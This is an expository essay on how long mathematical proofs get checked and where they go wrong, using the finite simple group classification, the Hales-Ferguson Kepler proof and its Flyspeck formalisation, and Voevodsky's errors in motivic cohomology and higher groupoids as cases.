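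Using the theorem also doesn't test it as well as one might hope, although in Granville's experience errors usually surface that way. Many applications of the classification go through the list of groups one by one, so a group missing from the list never comes up. *A Dumb Group Theory Question*, a 2018 blog post, gives an example. Two elements are enough to generate any finite simple group, and mathematicians prove this by checking each family and each sporadic group. A proof of such a result that didn't use the classification would be a real test, but none exists for this one. A reader comments on the post that a theorem about permutation groups, which Fein, Kantor and Schacher proved with the classification, had gone 35 years without a proof that avoids it.

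The history of the sporadic groups is better evidence for Gorenstein. Solomon notes that group theorists often predicted a sporadic group several years before anyone confirmed that it existed. They predicted the Monster, for example, in 1973 and constructed it in 1980. In such cases the analysis of centralisers led to a consistent description of an unknown group that they could not rule out. A missing group ought to leave similar traces, and specialists have found none since the 1970s, although they have been over much of the proof again. This makes the theorem very likely to be true. But that is a judgment about the whole subject by people who know it well, and it would not follow from combining checks of the individual papers.

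Some mathematicians remain cautious. Davies reports that Jean-Pierre Serre was very wary of accepting the proof. Aschbacher himself conceded that a new group might be found. If it resembled the known ones, the damage to the proof might be limited, but a group of a quite different kind would make the classification an open problem again.

### Who knows a theorem that no one has checked

Davies predicted that, even once the project was complete, fewer than a dozen people could claim a reasonable understanding of the main lines of the proof. It is therefore unclear who knows that the theorem is true.

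Habgood-Coote and Tanswell distinguish knowing that a theorem is true from knowing its proof. Anyone can know that a theorem is true by trusting reliable people, just as people could know from CERN's announcement that the Higgs boson exists. Knowing the proof means understanding how it goes and being able to carry it out. No individual can do that for the classification, but Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue that the community can, in the sense in which NASA knows how to build a space shuttle. One engineer knows about the software, a chemist knows about the fuel, and others know how the parts fit together. On this view, group theorists collectively knew the proof by 2004, provided that those who had written its parts still understood them.

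Someone who believes the proof has no serious undiscovered errors is reasoning that somebody would have noticed one by now and word would have spread. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell point out that this reasoning is sound only if people are looking for such errors, are good at finding them, and report them. They do not say that the community meets these conditions. Journals do not systematically publish errors, and people who find one more often write to the author to ask whether it matters. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell are firm that specialists could not have known in 1980 that the proof had no serious errors, because it had a very large one.

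Their account describes the difference between 1980 and 2004 correctly, but it does little to help the people involved tell which situation they are in. In 1980, too, each author vouched for a part, and a few people vouched for how the parts fitted together. The difference was that one part was incomplete, and almost everyone had to take its author's word that it was done.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes formal proof, is more sceptical. He has complained that more than thirty years after the announcement, the proof available to outsiders still seemed to rely on papers citing other papers that never appeared. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell think the complaint is reasonable. They say that anyone who requires that a single expert be able to survey a proof must drop the requirement, apply it to a community instead, or deny that the classification has a proof. They recommend the second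 option. But a community can lose its knowledge. The first proof depended heavily on knowledge that group theorists had never written down, including results that everyone regarded as well known, and the people who had that knowledge were retiring.

### The second-generation proof and formalisation

Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon began writing a new version of the proof in 1982 to deal with these problems. They wanted one series of books to give the complete argument from a short, explicit list of background results, correct the local errors, and make clear how the parts connect. Gorenstein died in 1992. In 2018 Solomon expected twelve volumes and hoped to finish by 2023. Ten had appeared by then, the last two with Inna Capdeboscq as a co-author.

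Solomon's progress report describes a gap between parts of the new proof, which its authors saw in advance. The methods for large groups of even type work when some 2-local subgroup contains at least four independent commuting elements of the same odd prime order. Quasithin groups have at most two, so groups with exactly three are covered by neither part. Aschbacher handled these groups in two papers for the original proof, but the new series uses a broader definition of "even", so his results need extending. The plan in the first volume was to leave the hardest part of this work to whoever solved the quasithin problem. Aschbacher and Smith kept to the original problem, and Solomon named the three-element case as the main obstacle to finishing on time. In 1980 nobody had compared the parts of the proof closely enough to see that one was missing. This time the authors had written down what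 each part must cover, so they could identify what was left.

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell compare the new series to a massive exercise in double-checking. It is not an independent second proof, because it takes the quasithin case from Aschbacher and Smith and all three of its original authors had worked on the first proof. Solomon's 1995 list of background results includes the basic properties of the sporadic groups, such as their Schur multipliers. An error like the one about M₂₂ could therefore enter the new proof in the same way, although decades of further work on those groups make this less likely. The series also has a page of errata.

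A formal proof would remove the uncertainty about missing parts, because a proof assistant rejects a proof that depends on an unfinished typescript. The odd order theorem of Feit and Thompson already has a formal proof, but one for the full classification remains a distant goal. Even stating the classification formally is a substantial task, since it requires exact definitions of every family and all 26 sporadic groups. Morrison (2018), in *classification of finite simple groups*, posted a first attempt to state it in Lean, which covered only the cyclic, alternating and Mathieu groups and left most of the details as placeholders. At a workshop at Tsinghua University in March 2026, Testa (2026), in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, was still discussing how to build a library of lemmas that would eventually lead to the classification.

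The number of pages may no longer be the main obstacle. AxiomMath, an AI company, has announced that its AI agents translated about 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a reference work mostly on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*. At the same rate, 10,000 pages of group theory would take about 21 million lines. But the Stacks Project is a single connected text, maintained by its contributors since 2005, while the original classification is spread over hundreds of articles, some of which cite unpublished work. The second-generation volumes will be a much better text to translate once the series is complete.

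## The Kepler conjecture: twelve referees and a formal proof

Group theorists do not yet have a formal proof of the classification, but the mathematician Thomas Hales and a large team have produced one for another result whose proof referees could not fully check. The Kepler conjecture, which Johannes Kepler asserted in 1611, states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. That arrangement, the face-centred cubic packing, fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Carl Friedrich Gauss proved the conjecture for packings in which the balls' centres form a regular lattice, but nobody had a convincing proof for irregular packings before 1998.

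Jeffrey Lagarias explains in his review *Dense sphere packings* (2015) that the difficulty already appears around a single ball. The Voronoi cell of a ball is the set of points closer to its centre than to any other centre. If the balls have radius 1, each cell in the face-centred cubic packing has volume √32, about 5.66, and the ball fills 74% of it. Other packings can contain smaller cells, so the conjecture cannot be proved by showing that √32 is the minimum. For example, twelve balls can touch a central one at the corners of a regular icosahedron, which gives the central ball a cell of volume about 5.55, of which it fills 75.5%. Cells of this shape cannot fill space, so there must be some wasted room nearby, and a proof has to show that this waste always cancels the gain.

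### Hsiang's proof of 1993

Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, claimed a proof around 1990 and published it, at about a hundred pages, in the *International Journal of Mathematics* in 1993. According to American Scientist's *The Proof Is in the Packing*, he tried to show that the cells surrounding any extra-dense cell must contain enough empty space to compensate for it. Hales (1994) gave explicit counterexamples to steps in the argument in *The status of the kepler conjecture*.

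A counterexample to a step is an arrangement of balls that satisfies the step's conditions but not its conclusion. A reader can confirm it by calculating distances, angles and volumes, without following the rest of the paper. Local checking is most effective here, because one false step shows that a proof fails as written.

Hsiang defended his proof of the Kepler conjecture in the *Mathematical Intelligencer* in 1995 and published a book on it some years later. *A new local invariant and simpler proof of Kepler's conjecture* (2017) still pursues a proof along his lines. Hales's verdict on Hsiang's proof needs support because he was a rival as well as a critic. *An Overview of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 1998) collects the opinions of other specialists. Doug Muder reported the consensus as "no one buys it". Gábor Fejes Tóth wrote that "the greater part of the work has yet to be done". Károly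 Bezdek studied Hsiang's work at length and found it far from complete or correct in all details.

Fejes Tóth complains that parts of the argument are missing, not that steps are false. In *Bounds for Local Density of Sphere Packings and the Kepler Conjecture*, Lagarias says that somebody might conceivably prove Hsiang's central inequality, but very likely only with an enormous computer calculation. The cells can have 40 or more faces each, and the argument has to consider up to twenty of them at a time. If Lagarias is right, a hundred pages of ordinary prose could not have covered all the cases.

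Gábor's father, László Fejes Tóth, had himself disclosed a gap in a proof on the same subject. In the early 1940s he proved, except for one estimate, that the icosahedral arrangement produces the smallest possible cell, and he admitted in a footnote that he had relied partly on intuition for that estimate. Hales and Sean McLaughlin proved the full result in 2010.

Hales doesn't say in his accounts what the journal's referees checked in Hsiang's paper. The episode therefore shows that false steps got through refereeing and into print, but not whether any referee had read and accepted them.

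### How Hales and Ferguson proved the conjecture

Hales worked on the problem full-time from January 1994. Samuel Ferguson, his graduate student, joined him, and they announced a proof in August 1998. Hsiang had allowed the local density around a ball to exceed that of the face-centred cubic packing if the density around its neighbours was lower. Hales wanted a measure of local density under which no ball could exceed the face-centred cubic value, so he had to change how the space between balls was divided among them.

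Hales and Ferguson combined Voronoi cells with the Delaunay decomposition, which cuts space into tetrahedra with corners at the centres of the balls. They called the resulting piece around each centre a decomposition star. It depends only on centres at distance at most 4, so finitely many numbers describe it. They gave each star a score that rises with the density around the ball. Hales's *A Computer Verification of the Kepler Conjecture* shows that if no star scores above a certain constant, about 0.443, the density of any packing inside a sphere of radius r is at most π/√18 + C/r for some constant C. As r grows, C/r tends to zero, which gives the Kepler conjecture.

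This reduction was risky because if some star had scored above the constant, the plan would have failed without settling whether the conjecture was true.

To show that no star does, they supposed that one did and looked at the balls near its centre. Dots for these neighbours, joined by lines where two are close together, form a planar graph on a sphere around the central ball. Hales proved that any star that reached the limit would give a graph that meets a long list of conditions, and he called such graphs tame. A computer search found more than 5,000 tame graphs.

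Two of these graphs come from the face-centred cubic packing and the equally dense hexagonal close packing. A separate analysis showed that their stars reach the limit but never exceed it. Ferguson's thesis dealt with a particularly difficult graph, which comes from placing one ball at each pole of a central ball and two rings of five balls between the poles. Linear programs eliminated nearly all the other graphs.

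A linear program looks for the best solution to a set of linear inequalities, or shows that they have none. The true conditions on a packing involve angles and volumes and are far from linear, so Hales and Ferguson replaced each nonlinear expression with a new variable and kept only some simple facts about it. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, illustrate this with two conditions, x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Writing y for x² gives x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4, which cannot all hold. The new system ignores the exact relation between x and y, so any solution to the original also satisfies the new system. If the new system has no solution, neither does the original. When a single linear program was too weak to exclude a graph, the computer split the problem into cases and tried each separately.

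The simple facts came from nonlinear inequalities, most of them in no more than six variables, because six edge lengths determine a tetrahedron. Hales and Ferguson proved these by interval arithmetic, in which the computer calculates a range that is certain to contain the true value, rather than a single rounded number. For example, to show that x − arctan x is positive whenever x lies between 1 and 2, the computer could subtract the range of arctan x from the range of x. The result lies between −0.11 and 1.22, which does not settle the question. A sharper estimate, based on derivatives at the midpoint, gives a range from 0.108 to 0.927, which proves the inequality. If the range still included zero, the computer would cut the interval in half and test each half. Hales and Ferguson each wrote their own version of this program and compared the results to catch bugs.

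### Four years of refereeing

Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, asked Hales to submit the proof, although its use of computers made him uneasy. According to *Proving the Proof* (Szpiro, 2006), MacPherson appointed twelve referees instead of the usual one to three, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, and they began in September 1998. During the review, Hales told the University of Pittsburgh's University Times that the referees had to check every step, including the computer code.

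The referees could not check everything, because the programs with their inputs and outputs took up three gigabytes. According to Szpiro, they only tested the material for consistency, reconstructed the thinking behind each step, and studied the assumptions and logic that Hales and Ferguson had used to design the code. They held seminars that ran for whole academic years.

The way the manuscript was written made it harder to check. Its 250 pages were split into five papers, each rather like a lab report written up when the computer finished a part. Notation and definitions varied slightly between papers, so anyone checking a step that relied on another paper first had to work out whether both used the same words in the same way. MacPherson asked for a rewrite, but Hales and Ferguson did not want to spend another year on it.

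In July 2002 Fejes Tóth reported that the referees were 99% certain that the proof was sound. They had found no errors or omissions, but they could not be sure without checking every line of code. MacPherson wrote to Hales that the referees had not been able to certify the proof and would not be able to in future, "because they have run out of energy". He added that a clearer manuscript might have led to a definite answer. By July 2002 the review had lasted a little under four years, so when people say it took seven, they seem to be counting up to publication.

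The referees may have been 99% certain that every step was right, or only that the method worked and any mistakes were repairable. Lagarias, whose history of the review Hales and colleagues quote, favours the looser meaning. He writes that the referees checked many specific assertions in detail, found them "essentially correct in every case", and came away strongly convinced that the approach was essentially correct. Their confidence came from checking a sample of steps and understanding the plan, and no one had collected verdicts on all the steps.

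The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and *Discrete and Computational Geometry* published the full text, about 270 pages, the following year. Szpiro reports that the *Annals* editors had meant to add a note warning that proofs of this type may be impossible to review in full. Hales (2022), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the editors issued a general policy on computer-assisted proofs at publication. Under this policy, referees may not check the computer part "line-by-line" but will examine how the authors guarded against mistakes.

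The proof by Hales and Ferguson was published without full certification from its referees, and nobody has refuted it. Some retellings wrongly say that referees certified the proof and somebody later refuted it. Specialists did reject Hsiang's proof, within a few years.

### The errors in the published text

The published text contained mistakes, although the referees had reported none. Hales and five colleagues described them in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), which came out of preparations for a formal proof. The largest revision concerns the main estimate, which bounds the scores of the regions into which the graph divides the sphere around a ball.

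The estimate is easiest to prove when the outline of every region is a simple polygon, a single closed loop that never meets itself. But a region may contain an island, a cluster of vertices that no edge joins to the outer boundary. The original proof slid the island rigidly across the sphere, without changing the scores that mattered, until it was close enough to another vertex for a new edge to join them. The proof did not account for the possibility that the island might first run into a vertex hidden behind an edge. The slide would then have to stop before a new edge could be added, because the centres of balls can never be less than 2 apart.

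The repair is a proof that this collision never happens. It uses thirteen lemmas and splits into four cases, according to the number and arrangement of edges between the two vertices. In one case, three edges with a common endpoint would have to pass between the vertices. Interval calculations show that the total angle available is less than 1.4 radians, while each of two gaps inside it must be at least 0.7, so the edges cannot fit.

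This oversight is of the same kind as Kempe's. Both proofs alter a configuration and then rely on a condition that held before the change. Kempe's proof was wrong because his condition could fail after the change. The condition that Hales and Ferguson needed always holds, so their proof only had a gap. A checker who read only the sentence describing the slide would have had to imagine the hidden vertex to object. Hales and Ferguson had already added one supplement to this part of the argument after their 1998 preprint, and the 2009 repair was another.

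*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* also lists more than forty smaller corrections. Many are misprints, such as "start" for "star". One changes 0.2274 to 0.02274. Two sections define the same term differently, and a list of conditions leaves out a case. The published text uses a pair of constants without defining them, because the definition given in a 2002 preprint was accidentally left out. There were also corrections to the computer code, including fixes for typing errors in the listings of the nonlinear inequalities.

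A few entries are more relevant to local checks. Lemma 10.14 applies results from an earlier section to a case that the section's assumptions exclude. The earlier proofs also work in that case, but a referee who read only the earlier section would have had no reason to check this. The same lemma combines two ways of dividing space that nobody had shown to be compatible, which is a clear error of combination. A different method and a routine calculation fixed the error.

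The error in Lemma 16.7 is simpler but took more work to repair. The proof wrongly treats a bound as following directly from Theorem 8.4. A referee could have caught this with a single local check, by comparing the two statements. The repair uses a new geometric argument and six computer calculations, and it proves the next lemma again without the missing bound.

None of the corrections threatens the theorem. Hales and colleagues call the fault in the main estimate the most significant error found, and Lagarias's review describes the whole revision as small. The referees were right if their 99% meant that the approach was sound, but wrong if it meant that every step in the text was justified. Some of the errors entered the text after they had finished, so it would be unfair to blame them for every one. Still, twelve referees working for years could not produce a list of corrections like the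 one that came from preparing the formal proof.

### A formal proof of a rewritten argument

Hales announced the formal proof project in January 2003, six months after the referees' report. He called it Flyspeck, a word expanded from the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". He writes in his retrospective that the project grew out of frustration and began as "an effort to bypass the referees", though he also believed that formal proof would become central to mathematics. Szpiro reports that Hales early on forecast 20 person-years of work, and Hales's retrospective gives the actual figure as about 20. The team announced the project's completion on 10 August 2014, according to experimentalmath.info's *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing* (2014).

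The formal proof is about half a million lines long, roughly eight times the length of Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did much of the work. They could divide it easily because the definitions and lemma statements served as a specification. Anyone could prove any lemma by any method, and the top level of the formal proof showed how the lemmas led to the theorem. Most of the proof is in HOL Light, but the classification of tame graphs is in Isabelle. The table gives the size of each part as Hales and colleagues report it.

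| Part of the proof | What the computer goes through | Proof assistant | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written argument | definitions and lemmas | HOL Light | about 5 hours |
| Tame graphs | about 2 billion graphs, leaving a list of 18,762 | Isabelle | a few hours |
| Linear programs | 43,078 programs | HOL Light | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | more than 23,000 inequalities | HOL Light | about 5,000 processor-hours |

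The inequalities take so long to verify because HOL Light derives the result of every sum and product as a theorem instead of using the processor's fast arithmetic.

Flyspeck checked a different proof from the one the referees had read. While Hales was revising the text for formalisation, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. Most of the length came from the decomposition stars, whose full definitions were extremely complicated. In 2007 Christian Marchal published a different way of dividing space. He seemed at first to claim a new proof of the conjecture, but his calculations were incomplete and he withdrew the claim. Hales rebuilt the proof around Marchal's partition, which was much simpler to describe but required more cases and longer computations.

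The new proof depends on the inequality that a weighted count of a ball's neighbours is never more than 12. A neighbour has weight 1 if it touches the ball, and the weight falls linearly to 0 as the distance between centres grows from 2 to 2.52. Although this inequality is short to state, proving it takes most of the work. The proof also uses a new collection of nonlinear inequalities, which Hales says is completely different from the one used in 1998. Lagarias describes the result as a second-generation proof, independent of the earlier one.

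The formal proof certifies the theorem but doesn't establish whether the proof published in 2006 is correct. Hales and colleagues state that they cannot claim the original proof is free of errors, or its code free of bugs. *Proving the Kepler Conjecture* (2017), a Cambridge University Press post announcing the formal proof's publication, says that it completely resolves whether "the proof" is valid, but this is true only of the new proof. Since the theorem is now secure, hardly anyone has a reason to finish checking the original proof.

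Formalisation turned up more mistakes. The team corrected hundreds of small errors and found a bug in the old Java program that listed the tame graphs, in a shortcut for symmetrical cases. The 1998 calculation had never triggered the bug, so its list was correct, but the bug caused two graphs to go missing from an early draft of the new proof. Rerunning the program on the original problem, or comparing its output with an independent list, would not have revealed the bug. Reading the code could have, but the referees had not been able to do that.

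### The hand-translated statement

HOL Light proves in a single session that the Kepler conjecture is true if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete. The team proved the inequalities separately, in many parallel sessions, and then used a modified version of HOL Light to combine the results. The modified version accepts a theorem from another session only when every definition, type and axiom behind the theorem is exactly the same in both sessions. Combining the results also confirmed that no inequality had been lost when the team distributed them among processors.

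For the tame graphs, Hales translated the statement of the Isabelle theorem and the definitions it uses into HOL Light by hand. The HOL Light proof uses this translation as an unproved assumption. An older tool for importing proofs was no longer maintained. Even a working tool would have had trouble, because the Isabelle proof runs generated code and accepts the answer, which HOL Light's kernel does not allow.

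Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project", which was designed to leave no inference to human judgment. If the HOL Light definition of "tame" admitted one graph that the Isabelle definition excludes, the HOL Light proof would rely on a claim that had never been proved in Isabelle. Neither system could detect the error, because each would have checked its own part correctly and the mistake would lie in how the results were combined.

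There are reasons not to worry much about the translation. Hales and colleagues point out that it was a rote task with no mathematical reasoning, and both systems take the long list of graphs from the same file. The logics of the two systems are also very similar. The definition of a planar graph needed more care. In Isabelle, a planar graph is anything that can be generated by a drawing procedure Hales devised around 1993, while elsewhere the proof uses a definition based on Euler's formula. Hales had to prove in HOL Light that the procedure did what the proof needed, which he remembers as very unpleasant. He worked from code that had been through three translations since the original Java.

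Several people have rechecked the proof. A second check of the nonlinear inequalities, run at Radboud University in October 2014, took about 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results. According to Hales's retrospective, at least three parties have run every part of the proof: the Flyspeck team, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. Mark Adams exported the main part step by step and replayed it in HOL Zero, a related proof assistant built to be especially trustworthy. Hales and colleagues believe this effectively removes any risk of error in that part.

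These checks are strong evidence against a hardware fault or a bug in HOL Light, but they are less independent than they look because Urban and Adams both co-wrote the official account. More importantly, rerunning the files, even in another system, cannot show that the translated definitions match the Isabelle ones, so somebody has to compare the two versions by reading them. Adams recommends that anyone auditing a formal proof assume malicious intent and not argue that an innocent mistake would be improbable. Most of that work requires training in the proof assistants rather than expertise in sphere packing, so many more people could do it than could have refereed the original paper.

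In 2018 Freek Wiedijk wrote an automatic translation of the graph classification from Isabelle into the programming language OCaml, and John Harrison turned the result, partly by hand, into HOL Light definitions. Alexey Solovyev's experiments suggest that HOL Light could then verify the whole classification in about 3,000 hours, which would remove the need for the assumption. When Hales wrote his retrospective in 2022, nobody had checked whether Harrison's translation agreed with Hales's own.

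## Voevodsky's errors in motivic cohomology and higher groupoids

Unlike Hales, who took up formal proof because referees could not finish checking his work, Vladimir Voevodsky took it up after finding a mistake in a paper of his that other mathematicians had been studying for years. Voevodsky was a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and won the Fields Medal in 2002. An earlier paper, which he wrote with Mikhail Kapranov before he began graduate school, had a false main theorem. Voevodsky (2014) described both errors in *Univalent Foundations*, the slides of a public lecture.

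### A lemma that seminars had studied since 1993

Motivic cohomology attaches a family of groups to each algebraic variety, a shape defined by polynomial equations, much as ordinary cohomology does for a topological space. Soon after Spencer Bloch published a groundbreaking paper in 1986, Andrei Suslin found a mistake in its first lemma, before Voevodsky entered the field. A new proof, made public in 1993, replaced one paragraph of Bloch's paper with 30 pages, and mathematicians took many more years to accept it. Suslin, Eric Friedlander and Voevodsky avoided Bloch's lemma by relying instead on "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers", which Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93.

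A presheaf F assigns a group F(U) to each variety U, with a restriction map whenever one variety is an open part of another. For example, F(U) could be the group of functions on U that are never zero, under multiplication. A presheaf "with transfers" also has maps for certain many-valued functions between varieties.

The correction is in Mazza, Voevodsky and Weibel (2006), in *Lecture Notes on Motivic Cohomology*. It concerns a very small neighbourhood S of finitely many points, covered by two open sets U and V, and the sequence

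0 → F(S) → F(U) ⊕ F(V) → F(U ∩ V) → 0.

If the sequence is exact, an element over S is determined by its restrictions to U and V, and elements over U and V that agree on the overlap come from a single element over S. Exactness also implies that every element over the overlap is the difference of one from U and one from V. For functions that are never zero, "difference" means quotient, and this last property can fail on larger varieties, such as an affine elliptic curve.

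Under the corrected lemma, if two open sets U₀ and V cover S, then U₀ contains a smaller open set U such that U and V still cover S and the sequence is exact for U and V. Mazza and colleagues remark in one sentence that the original lemma "omitted the passage from U0 to U". Their proof needs the smaller set because it applies an earlier theorem that requires affine varieties, which polynomial equations can define in ordinary coordinate space. U₀ may not be affine, but it contains an affine open set that includes the finitely many points that matter. The weaker lemma is enough because the next result takes a limit over smaller and smaller neighbourhoods, and shrinking each one first doesn't change the limit.

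Voevodsky doesn't number the lemma in his slides, but the dates and the lectures match, so this is very probably the one he meant. He gave the lectures behind the book in 1999–2000, while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky says he discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma contained a mistake and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars from 1993 onwards and used it in their work without noticing the mistake. Using the paper did not expose it because the weaker lemma turned out to be enough for every application.

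This is good evidence that step-by-step checking can work. If the original proof ran like the corrected one, it applied a theorem without meeting one of its conditions, and a local check can find that error by comparing two statements. The seminar groups probably never checked the step, and as far as anyone knows, none of them checked it and wrongly passed it.

But Deligne was one of the originators of the idea of motivic cohomology, and he followed the whole argument with Voevodsky in the room. Voevodsky was also working through the proof again to lecture on it, and he does not say which of them first saw the problem. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether less expert people, each given a single step, would have found it.

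### The theorem on higher groupoids

The other error concerns a way of describing spaces with algebra. An ∞-groupoid is an algebraic object that has objects for the points of a space, 1-morphisms for the paths between points, 2-morphisms for the deformations of one path into another, 3-morphisms for the deformations of those deformations, and so on. Alexander Grothendieck suggested that ∞-groupoids should describe every homotopy type, which is what remains of a space when one ignores stretching, shrinking and thickening.

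The difficulty begins with joining three paths, because the result depends on which two are joined first. Suppose that every path, including a joined one, takes one minute, so each half of a joined path runs at double speed. When a and b are joined first, a takes a quarter of a minute in the final path. When b and c are joined first, a takes half a minute. The two results follow the same route at different speeds, so they are not equal, though one deforms into the other. Grothendieck's answer was to let the laws of composition hold only up to a higher morphism, which makes the ∞-groupoid "weak". In a "strict" one, they hold exactly.

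Kapranov and Voevodsky (1991), in *∞-groupoids and homotopy types*, claimed that strict ∞-groupoids are enough to model homotopy types. They let paths have different lengths, so that joining paths adds their lengths and is exactly associative, and they extended this idea to higher dimensions. Only the inverses of morphisms remained weak. They had announced the result in a short note, *∞-Groupoids as a model for a homotopy category*, which may be why accounts date the theorem anywhere from 1989 to 1991. According to *Semi-strictification of (∞, n)-categories* (2025), a correct proof would have called into question the need for weak models.

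In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the theorem could not be true. Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, showed that no strict groupoid can describe the ordinary two-dimensional sphere, even if one ignores everything above dimension three. The reason is a short calculation. Let a and b be 2-morphisms from the constant path at a point to itself. One can combine them one after the other, a ∘ b, or side by side, a ∗ b. In a strict groupoid, the two operations obey the interchange rule

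(a ∗ b) ∘ (c ∗ d) = (a ∘ c) ∗ (b ∘ d).

If e is the 2-morphism that does nothing, then

a ∘ b = (a ∗ e) ∘ (e ∗ b) = (a ∘ e) ∗ (e ∘ b) = a ∗ b,

a ∘ b = (e ∗ a) ∘ (b ∗ e) = (e ∘ b) ∗ (a ∘ e) = b ∗ a.

In a strict groupoid, a ∗ b and b ∗ a are exactly equal. In a space, one can turn a ∗ b into b ∗ a only by sliding a past b, and a can pass on either side. On the sphere, these two ways of sliding can be different, with no deformation from one to the other. A strict groupoid can't represent this difference because it has no sliding step.

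To prove this, Simpson supposed that some strict groupoid matched the two-dimensional sphere up to dimension three. He could then use exact commutativity to separate the third homotopy group, which classifies maps from a three-dimensional sphere, from the rest of the structure. This would produce a nonzero element of the two-dimensional sphere's third cohomology group, but that group is zero because the sphere has only two dimensions.

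Simpson acknowledged that mathematicians had known the basic phenomenon for some time. Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins had shown that groupoids with strict inverses do not describe every homotopy type, and Kapranov and Voevodsky cite this on the second page of their article. They thought that weak inverses avoided the problem, but the calculation above uses no inverses. Voevodsky recalls that he and Kapranov had considered a criticism like Simpson's and had convinced each other that it did not apply. He doesn't say what the criticism was, but it may well have been this one.

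### Fifteen years with two incompatible papers

Simpson concluded that if two of the earlier proof's propositions are true, then its main corollary is false, but he did not say which step was wrong. He suspected that the error was in the treatment of identity elements, the morphisms that do nothing, and thought the argument might prove a corrected theorem in which identities are weak.

Joachim Kock's *Weak identity arrows in higher categories*, written in 2005, reports that Simpson had concluded there must be an error in one of the two papers. Simon Henry wrote in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) that most people seemed to accept Simpson's paper, but that as far as he knew it was still unclear where the mistake in the other paper was.

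Voevodsky states in his slides that until the autumn of 2013, fifteen years after Simpson's paper, he was sure he and Kapranov were right. Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* later quoted him as saying that the main theorem was "plainly wrong", not just missing a step in its proof. He said they had proved the claim in all the difficult cases, but it was false in the simple one, which they had never bothered to check. He added a warning to their paper's entry in his list of publications, crediting Simpson.

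Even then, nobody had publicly shown which step failed. Hadzihasanovic (2020) did so in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* by splitting the theorem into two parts. The first part states that certain collections of diagrams describe all homotopy types, and he proved a version of it. The second states that these collections are equivalent to strict ∞-groupoids, and the mistake is in one sentence of its proof, in Lemma 3.4. That sentence wrongly claims that if two diagrams with the same boundary represent the same morphism of the strict groupoid, then a series of elementary moves leads from one to the other. The moves include changing the brackets and adding or removing cells that do nothing.

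Hadzihasanovic's counterexample uses the two ways of sliding a past b. Both represent the morphism that does nothing, but on the sphere neither can be deformed into the other, so no series of moves connects them. Others had already doubted this lemma. Henry emphasises a different problem in *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018). He writes that Kapranov and Voevodsky underestimated the complexity of pasting diagrams, which show how cells fit together. Their article omits the detailed definitions on the grounds that the subtleties "will not play any essential role".

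In the motivic paper, checking the steps uncovered the flaw even though nobody had a reason to doubt the conclusion. With the groupoids, Simpson's counterexample was a strong argument against the conclusion, but it did not show which step was wrong. Voevodsky says the situation lasted so long partly because, without a faulty step to look at, he could not tell whether the mistake was in his paper or in Simpson's. Anyone can check Lamé's counterexample to Legendre by doing a sum, but Simpson's was another proof in the same difficult subject, so it needed checking too.

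For two decades the paper resembled what AI safety researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion in which nobody can identify the wrong step. But the paper is only eighteen pages long, and much of the difficulty in finding the error came from omitted detail. Several of its proofs consist of "Obvious" or "Left to the reader". Hadzihasanovic blames the lack of detail, along with the intricacy of the subject, for Simpson's failure to find the mistake. The false sentence was in print, and it begins with "Therefore". A checker who asked why it followed could have refused to accept it without knowing a counterexample, so the case does not show that local checks fail on obfuscated arguments.

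### Why readers did not check

The motivic error frightened Voevodsky, and he did not think it was an accident. In his view, readers hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from an author they trust, is hard to check, and looks like arguments they know to be correct. He also thought the groupoid theorem stood for so long because of reputation, since he and Kapranov were both well known by 1998. Simpson's paper raised enough doubt that other researchers stopped using the theorem, but nobody came forward to challenge Voevodsky and Kapranov.

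The explanation fits the motivic lemma well, since the false version differs from the true one only by omitting a step that shrinks a set. It also fits Goldston and Yıldırım's preprint, whose false lemma looked routine. It explains less convincingly how the groupoid paper got into print, because Voevodsky had little reputation in 1991. Suslin also caught Bloch's mistake soon after publication, so specialists do sometimes check the technical lemmas of an important paper. Voevodsky inferred what people had read from the errors they missed. Surveys of referees are more direct evidence of how they read.

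### From the motivic error to univalent foundations

Around the time he found the motivic error, Voevodsky was working on what he called 2-theories, in which some of the formulas were three-dimensional diagrams. Writing the proofs out rigorously would have taken enormous effort, and the text would have been very hard to read. He asked who would make sure that he had not made a mistake here, if mistakes in much simpler arguments took years to surface. He estimated that a mathematician's work is 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification, according to *Univalent Foundations*, an Institute for Advanced Study abstract of one of his talks. He largely stopped following his curiosity and decided that computers had to check mathematical reasoning.

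The groupoid error did not prompt this decision, although retellings sometimes conflate the two. *Voevodsky's contribution to the foundation of mathematics* (Grayson, 2022) reproduces an email from September 2002 in which Voevodsky asks whether anyone is working on a computer language for storing and verifying mathematics. He accepted Simpson's result only eleven years later, and he told Nautilus that the error was then "like a little present" because it strengthened his case.

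Voevodsky looked for a practical proof assistant around 2000 and could not find one. He recalled that computer verification was almost a forbidden subject among mathematicians, and named Hales and Simpson among the few who persisted with it. He concluded that the obstacle was the foundations of mathematics, which logicians had designed to show that mathematics could be made rigorous in principle and which were awkward for everyday work on a computer.

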